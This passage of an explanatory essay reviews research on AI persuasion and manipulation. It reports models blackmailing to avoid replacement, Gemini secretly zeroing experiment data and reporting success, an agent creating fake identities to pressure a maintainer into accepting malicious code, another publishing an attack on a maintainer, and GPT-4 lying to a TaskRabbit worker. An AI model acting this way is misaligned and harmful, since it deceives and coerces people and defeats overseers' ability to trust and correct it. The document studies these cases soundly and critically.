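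Suppose the model has to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is not. It can put the clock in the cupboard while she watches, send her out of the room, and then remove the clock. This reverses the Sally test, because the model has to create the false belief instead of predicting what someone who holds it will do. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the clock is in the cupboard, or require the model to achieve up to three goals at once.

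Six models each tried 600 tasks, and 40 people each tried 15. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of its tasks and was the only model to do better than people. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded in 350, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 209 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku in none. Both people and models succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most other models.

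To succeed by reasoning, a model has to work out what each character will see, and therefore believe, after each possible move. That would involve both theory of mind and counterfactual simulation. But Slater and colleagues caution that a model might find shortcuts. The models' success varied more across settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did, which suggests it depended partly on the wording. The comparison with people is inexact because people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text.

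The same experiment gives another reason to distrust quizzes about mental states. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the required beliefs had already formed. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 created the beliefs but answered at least one question wrongly. In another 62, it answered every question correctly but failed to create the beliefs.

These results are compatible with o3's failure against the bot. Slater and colleagues' characters go wherever the model sends them, and their beliefs depend only on what they have witnessed, so the model never has to find out what anyone thinks. This makes the task closer to the revealed version of MindGames, in which o3 also did well. Together, the two studies suggest that 2025 models could work out how to change someone's mind if they knew what that person thought. They leave open how well these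 models could find out what a stranger believes.

### What happens when the AI has to slow down

Larger experiments offer a simpler explanation of how models persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations in total. In the first three, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included several leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

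The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

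The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. People's ratings of the AI fit this pattern too. The restriction lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about seven.

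A message tailored to its listener can be short, so a persuader that relied on understanding its listener should have been less affected by the limits on speed and length. But short replies leave less room for tailoring, and the researchers reduced speed and length together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters persuaded more per claim. They may have chosen better arguments, or had a better sense of what their listener needed to hear. But human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts,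 which counts against the second explanation.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade people with information, so its reliance on information was partly a result of the experiment's design. Finding out whether another approach would work better requires varying the instructions.

### Does it help to know who is listening?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. It gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6.

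Two of the less successful strategies depend heavily on the listener's state of mind. Moral reframing presents a case in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing draws people out about their own experiences and views. Both did significantly worse than the plain instruction. If the models persuaded mainly by understanding people, one would expect these strategies to do better. But the models may have carried them out badly, and o3's poor results against the bot suggest that the models were not especially good at drawing out a partner.

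Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with such details and with age, gender, party and other characteristics. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect on average, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

This seems to conflict with o3's jump from 43% to 94% when it could see people's survey answers, but that jump comes from very few games. A profile is also unusually useful in MindGames, because someone's attitude to development speed largely determines which of three invented proposals they should like. It is less obvious how to use someone's age or party to change their mind about a housing policy.

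The models may still have adapted to their listeners despite the small effect of personalisation, because a model can respond to what someone has just typed without having a profile of them. In the same study, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversation may have worked better because the model could answer people's doubts or because it had room for more claims, but the comparison does not separate these explanations.

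Models can also predict people's reactions to some extent without being told who the people are. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief before and after. They then gave four language models each transcript and the starting rating, and asked them to predict the final one. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and predictions were typically off by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not reliably improve the predictions.

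Some of that accuracy could come from the starting rating alone, since a person who begins at 90 has little room to move up. Still, a moderately good prediction is useful to a persuader that can compare several draft replies before sending one.

### Choosing among a dozen replies

Hackenburg and colleagues built such a persuader in their 2025 study. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, given the conversation so far. They call this predictor a reward model. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. If h is the conversation so far, yᵢ a possible reply and r the predicted shift, the system sent the yᵢ with the largest value of

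r(h, yᵢ).

Using a reward model to choose among possible replies raised the persuasive effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points on average. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. The reward model helped the large commercial models less, by about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies to the same message varied less.

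The procedure is similar to the shop's, but uses predictions instead of sales figures. As in the reward game, the system uses a model of people's responses to predict the effect of each possible reply before sending one, which is a limited form of counterfactual simulation.

The reward model's input includes everything the person typed, so the model may also have learned to represent the person's doubts and beliefs. That would be theory of mind, but the experiment did not test for such representations.

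The replies that the reward model selected for the downloadable models contained more information, about 1.2 more claims per conversation, than the ones those models would otherwise have sent, but were slightly less accurate.

### The cost in accuracy

That loss of accuracy was part of a wider pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims against web searches, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

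The false claims do not seem to explain why these conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that produces claims rapidly may run out of accurate ones it can recall. In the courtroom game, false claims were associated with larger shifts in belief, but the prosecutor had only a short list of evidence to draw on.

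False claims did not hurt the persuaders either. In the 2026 experiments, the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Money and the passage of time

People can say they changed their minds without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to give money. In their last 2026 experiment, 18 professional canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence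 and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on every persuasive mechanism in the questionnaire, including emotional appeal and encouragement to plan a donation. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Donating a pound they had just received was also a small sacrifice for participants, and professional canvassers may be more effective in person than by typing.

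Most of the effects faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another pound, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

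### Persuasion that is not manipulation

None of these totals measures how much manipulation took place. Someone who donates after learning what a pound can buy for a child has acted on a good reason, if the information is true. But an experiment that measures only the donation would record the same success if the canvasser had made the information up.

False claims are a clearer case, because if a person changes their mind over a false statistic they cannot check, the influence depends on their ignorance, whatever the model represented when it produced the statistic. Persuasive models therefore misled people in some conversations. But most of their claims were accurate, and the false ones seem to have been no more effective than the true ones, so these studies are not evidence that the models' advantage came mainly from deceit.

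Whether persuading people through the number of claims can be manipulative depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little weight, or that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular listener finds convincing. In either case, accurate claims would give people reasons. But people may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing them. A persuader that flooded them with claims to produce this effect would be exploiting a weakness. Researchers could test for this by padding a good case with irrelevant facts. If people found the padded version more persuasive, they would be responding to quantity rather than reasons.

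MindGames comes closer to manipulation, because a persuader wins by exploiting the bot's ignorance to make it choose A when it would choose B if it had all the facts. When o3 could see the bot's information and preferences, it found the right facts to withhold in 65% of games. However, o3 had been instructed to win, and its victim was a program. The role-players never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have chosen on the same facts, but they too could end up with A because nobody had told them about B.

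Shen and colleagues studied the difference between manipulation and its effects more directly. In some of their conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot or, in others, promoting the person's well-being. The researchers scored the transcripts with four published methods of detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Of the resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A conversation may contain manipulative language without changing the person's beliefs, or change them without any manipulation that these methods detect. Researchers therefore have to examine both a system's tactics and how far it changes people's beliefs to find out whether it manipulates them.

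## Do AI systems given only a goal turn to manipulation?

If people give an AI system only a goal, such as selling a particular product, and it manipulates someone to reach that goal, its tactics did not come from its instructions. But instructions rarely contain only a goal. They may also describe the user's weaknesses or rule out honest ways of succeeding, so interpreting each result requires knowing exactly what instructions the system received.

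Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether teaching a model psychological tactics makes it better at steering people toward harmful choices. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that did not exist, or a cheap one whose subscription would eventually exceed the budget. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

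GPT-4o played three versions of the adviser. The neutral version was told to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user towards one of the harmful options. It was promised 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose a different harmful option, and none if the user chose the good one. The third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

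| Problem and switch | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract puts the neutral adviser's rate of harmful switches for purchases at 35.8%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

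Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not lead more people to choose harmful options. With the list, people's ratings shifted somewhat more for purchases but less for emotional problems. The list may also have made the adviser easier to suspect. Among people discussing purchases, 28.9% of those whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective. GPT-4o had probably already learned many of these tactics from human writing, so the list may have added little.

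However, the adviser without the list was given more than a goal. Its instructions told it to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and about the vulnerabilities that went with the user's personality, which it knew from a questionnaire. An accurate comparison would also have worked against its goal, because it would have favoured the good option. The experiment therefore shows that a model can mislead people without a list of tactics, but not that it would look for their weaknesses without being told to. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose.

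### A goal with an instruction not to deceive

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a model does when given only a goal. The 10,101 participants were from the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and most of them talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a covert goal, such as turning the person against a public policy, getting them to put imaginary savings into a certain fund, or making them prefer one of two food supplements.

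For some participants, the model's instructions also told it to use specific manipulative cues. For others, the instructions mentioned no cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model searched for these in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies written under instructions to use them, and in 8.8% of replies written without such instructions.

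Even the lower rate could affect many conversations. If every reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37.

The true share would be lower if cues tended to cluster in the same conversations.

Gemini used manipulative cues without being told to. But Akbulut and colleagues did not test it on the same policies without giving it a side to defend, so the goal may not have caused all the cues. Some cues may also have been fair. For example, a warning that a policy would close the local hospital might frighten someone and still be a good reason to oppose it.

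More frequent cues did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences more often, but was not significantly better at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the version without such instructions.

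People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations do not show which cues worked, since the model might have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

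Simulated users give a neater but less reliable result. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a private objective in each of 1,000 dialogues, with GPT-4o playing the user. Manipulation scores tended to be higher when the user resisted less, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation. GPT-4o also judged the dialogues, so its overall impression of a conversation may have influenced both the manipulation and resistance scores.

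The models in these dialogues mostly avoided crude tactics. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and outright denial of facts never appeared. Four of the five models rated highest for general ability scored worst for manipulation. The exception was GPT-5.4, which suggests that a capable model can have a goal without manipulating people as heavily as the other four did.

### When honesty would cost the model its goal

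A system may be more likely to mislead people when honest methods would fail. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, 2026) tested this and other influences on six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios. They varied the incentives, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. They counted distorting or withholding information as manipulation and made no claims about what the models intended.

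In one task, a model played a seller who knew a product's true features and defects, and a scripted buyer asked five factual questions. The product's quality affected the rate of misleading and false answers more than three times as strongly as the instructions or the incentive did. Honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale, so this result fits the idea that models mislead people when honesty would not achieve the goal.

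In another task, two models divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. If s is one model's claim and s′ is the other's, the first received

100 × s / (s + s′).

Suppose both models truly value the tokens at 50. If both say so, each gets 50 tokens, but a model that claims 150 gets 75. The researchers sometimes subtracted a penalty for false claims, and the size of that penalty mattered more than twice as much as the instructions. Five of the models lied less as the penalty grew, while Llama's behavior hardly changed.

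A model that manipulated more than its rivals in one task did not reliably do so in another. To compare two tasks, Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models in each and calculated the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tasks. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings. The average correlation across the ten pairs formed by the first five tasks was only 0.055. For example, the model that was most manipulative in a debating task was the least manipulative in a selling task.

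With six models, a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction arises by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result for any one pair of tasks is weak evidence. The tasks also measured different things, such as false answers in one and a shift in simulated jurors' beliefs in another. Still, the average correlation gives no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that one test could measure, so a model that is honest when selling may still be dishonest when bargaining.

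A sixth task involved withholding information. A model sorted emails for a manager. Under its hidden instructions, messages on a certain topic counted against its performance, but it was not told to hide them. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the models misfiled messages on that topic over 25 percentage points more often than other messages. Claude almost never did. The goal gave the models a reason to keep the manager uninformed, but because they also had permission to manipulate, the task did not test the effect of a goal alone.

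### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known test of this kind came from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that the company tested 16 models from several developers in invented workplaces. In one scenario, a model read company emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. It could send a message threatening to reveal the affair.

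According to The Decoder, nobody had prompted the model to act maliciously. In a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

However, the researchers had given the models a motive for blackmail, a secret and a way to use it. They acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer other options. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. A more informative comparison would give the models a realistic way to object to being replaced and count how many still made the threat.

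Some philosophers would call blackmail coercion, but it also fits the working definition of manipulation, since the threat exploits fear of exposure and gives no good reason to keep the model. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence for this claim about planning.

Later Claude models stopped doing this in the original test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem had also surfaced in an assessment Anthropic ran while training Claude 4. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. Anthropic had trained the models on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, refuse to do harm and explain why. The zero scores are encouraging, but they come from a familiar test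 and do not show how a model will behave in a different situation.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new simulations. In one simulation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and been overruled by the project's leader. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, then reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the leader questioned it directly.

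Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the intervention in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, secretly intervened once. The other ten models never concealed an intervention in 200 runs, though many changed or halted the experiment and told the team.

Nobody had told Gemini to mislead its coworkers, who would have gone on believing that the experiment had worked. But Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and had refined this one partly by trying it on Gemini. In 12 of its runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. The runs show that a model can deceive without being told to, but not how often this would happen in a real laboratory.

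### Pressure on two software maintainers

AI systems have also targeted real people. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone can propose changes and volunteers called maintainers decide which to accept.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

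In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. Scientific American reported that the agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had first researched the people who maintained the project.

The testers had given the agents a goal that called for hacking. TechSpot reported that they had also allowed internet access and switched off safeguards against malicious activity to measure the models' full abilities. But the challenges took place on simulated networks, and according to The Decoder, nobody had told the agent to create fake identities. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agent itself decided to attack through the software project.

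This is stronger evidence than the blackmail test, because the researchers had not planted a victim or a secret for the agent to use. But it was one failed attempt, under conditions that ordinary users would not normally have. The technical paper also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real, so it might have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise.

In the other case, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, said in February 2026 that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues report that he had rejected the agent's code and that the agent attacked him to coerce him into changing his mind. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions and tools for personal use.

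Attacking someone's reputation puts pressure on him without giving him a better reason to accept the code. But the owner of such an agent can tell it in advance how to respond to rejection, so the published attack alone is not enough to tell whether the agent was only trying to get its code accepted or was following instructions to retaliate. The owner's instructions and the agent's records from before the rejection would help settle this.

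### How far people prompted GPT-4

A famous story from 2023 shows how much such records can matter. In the usual version, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to him about being human. Harari has cited the story as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

The transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people planned much of this. The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card. A researcher operated the web browser, following the model's commands.

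The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 then hit another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this proposal with the thought that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to him for help. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped the run there, and notes that the lie came only after this intervention.

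The worker solved one puzzle. While GPT-4 was asking for help with a second, he jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and decided to make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment. Nobody had suggested this answer, although the model already had a false identity to protect because of its human name.

Quanta Magazine calls chatbots improvisation machines and points out that the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with CAPTCHAs. The excuse was therefore a statistically likely thing for Mary Brown to say. GPT-4 could have produced the lie without much ingenuity, but the lie could still win the worker's sympathy.

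The lie may have had little effect. The worker had already solved one puzzle before he asked his question, so he might have solved the second anyway. His solution to the second also came too late, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it. The case is good evidence that a 2023 model could invent a deceptive excuse, but weak evidence that it could devise a manipulative plan or that its excuse changed what the worker did.

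### Does role-play make the effect less real?

Quanta Magazine makes a similar criticism of a story by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the Apollo Research test that the magazine examined, the testers told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and gave it an invented company email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton said he had based his remarks on a different document. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it.

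The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way. Someone who agrees to fetch coffee does not start gathering resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She may be right that AI systems will not develop a drive to survive, but the seller in the simulated shop could mislead a buyer about a defect without one, because a false answer helped make the sale.

Another sceptical explanation is that models have no aims of their own and are continuing a familiar kind of story. Human writing contains many tales of machines that turn on their makers, and in a scenario with an impending replacement and a secret affair, blackmail is the obvious next event. Anthropic's success in training on new stories about well-behaved AI characters fits this explanation but does not prove it, since good examples might also suppress behaviour that had another cause.

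The explanation matters for predicting what a model will do. If it is only following a story, its behaviour should depend mostly on how the scene is written and little on the incentive. Zaman and colleagues found evidence for both possibilities. In the bargaining task, five models lied less when lying cost more, which looks like a response to the goal. In another game, where models chose how much to contribute to a common pool, the wording of their instructions mattered about three times as much as the incentive.

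Role-play is harmless to an audience that knows about it, such as people watching Iago lie in *Othello*. The TaskRabbit worker and the software maintainer, however, had not agreed to take part in a performance. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, it would have entered the project whether or not the agent was role-playing. Mitchell, who doubts that these systems have desires, warned that one with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

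Whether a model is playing a role could still affect how easily people can stop it. Researchers could repeat the hacking challenge on a closed network with simulated maintainers and, in some runs, tell the agent that the maintainers are real people outside the exercise. If it then left them alone, telling agents clearly who is real might work as a safeguard. If it kept pressing them, a belief that it was playing a game could not explain its behaviour.

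## Do current AI systems lack imagination, and what would it add?

Premise 2, the claim that no machine has imagination, may be true of some abilities and false of others, so each needs its own evidence. Results on theory of mind are mixed. GPT-5 could plant false beliefs in simulated characters, but o3 failed to find out what a guarded bot knew and wanted. Researchers have tested the other three abilities in different ways.

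### Imagery

There is no agreed test for mental imagery in machines, because a mental image is an experience and tests measure behaviour. Psychologists ask people how vivid their mental pictures are, but we would learn little from a language model's answer, since the model has learned from human writing how people describe such pictures. Researchers could instead give the system a task that seems to require images, but success would show only that it can do the task.

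In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted such a task from a 1989 study. In one of the original items, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new items so that the answers would not be in the models' training data, and gave the full set of 60 to models and 100 people. People averaged 2.85 out of 5, GPT-5 3.35, and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. Most older and cheaper models did worse than people.

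The successful models probably worked out the shapes in words. GPT-5's score fell to 2.04 when the researchers kept its reasoning to a minimum. o3's score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it also drew a picture at each step, but poor drawings could explain that drop, since image generators often combine shapes incorrectly. McCarty and Morales call the ability a form of mental imagery that may not involve pictures. People who think an image has to be a picture will disagree, and scores on this task can't settle that disagreement.

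Studying people with aphantasia is a better way to find out whether manipulation depends on imagery. They make up 1% to 4% of the population, and according to McCarty and Morales they do almost as well as others on tasks that supposedly require mental images. They tend to report using verbal strategies. Among the 100 people in the experiment, those who reported stronger imagery did slightly worse, if anything.

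However, these tasks involve shapes and scenes, so they are only indirect evidence about social skill. If people understand each other by applying general rules, as the theory theory holds, aphantasia should not affect that skill. It might if they rely on simulation, which *Theory of Mind after Severe Acquired Brain Injury* describes as drawing on personal experience and emotions.

Researchers could test whether mental imagery helps a persuader by having people with and without aphantasia play that role in MindGames. If those with aphantasia won less often, that would suggest imagery is useful. It would be necessary only if no one with aphantasia could win by understanding the target.

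### Practising in a learned simulator

The idea that intelligent behaviour relies on an internal model of the world is older than AI. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that, after learning a maze, rats could take shortcuts they had never walked.

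*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and people apply it even to programs that generate video. Here it means a learned internal simulator that predicts the results of an action.

Dreamer, a program from Google DeepMind, shows how an agent can use one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, which trains three neural networks together: a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training repeats these steps:

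1. Dreamer plays a game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The world model compresses each image into a short code. It learns to predict the next code and the reward from the codes and actions so far.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The actor then responds to the predicted result, and so on for 16 steps, without the game.
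4. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after the last step.
5. Training makes the actor's choices more likely if the imagined run turned out better than the critic had expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

In slightly simplified form, the value of an imagined run is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v₁₆.

Here r₁ to r₁₅ are the predicted rewards, v₁₆ is the critic's estimate at the last step, and γ is 0.997, so a reward counts slightly less with each step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. The critic can therefore make Dreamer pursue distant rewards even though each imagined run is short.

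Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Collecting a diamond takes a long series of steps, including making an iron pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer improves "by imagining future scenarios", and this is literally true if imagining means counterfactual simulation, because the actor learns from the predicted results of actions it has not taken. Deep Blue also calculated the consequences of its moves, but its programmers gave it the rules of chess, whereas Dreamer had to learn how its world works. Premise 2 is therefore false in this sense of imagination.

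However, Dreamer imagines only during training. When it plays, the actor chooses each action directly, without simulating alternatives first. The adversaries that learned to steer people's choices similarly practised on a model of people and then used what they had learned.

### Do language models look ahead?

Dreamer's designers built a simulator into it. Ordinary language models are instead trained to predict text, so researchers disagree about whether they contain a world model. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argued that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he thinks that models which write one fragment at a time lack world models in principle. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic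 Enhancement* (2026) makes the milder criticism that language models can represent the state of a game but are "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

Rhyming poetry is a good test of whether a model looks ahead. A model could write a line fragment by fragment and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme first. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line.

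The researchers then suppressed those patterns and added one for "green". This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break. When they inserted a word in the same way in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The planned word therefore helped to cause the ending. But they found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

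Later work suggests that this kind of planning depends on the model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents "accountant" should next write "an", not "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably, and suppressing its representation of the coming word made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

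A representation can also exist without affecting what the model writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in large models from three families. To find out whether the models used this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, as an improviser would.

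Other results are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of rhyme planning in 23 models, some with only a billion parameters. Jacopin looked for it in four small models and did not find it. When he replaced the state at the line break, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. He calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because his models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his tools were cruder.

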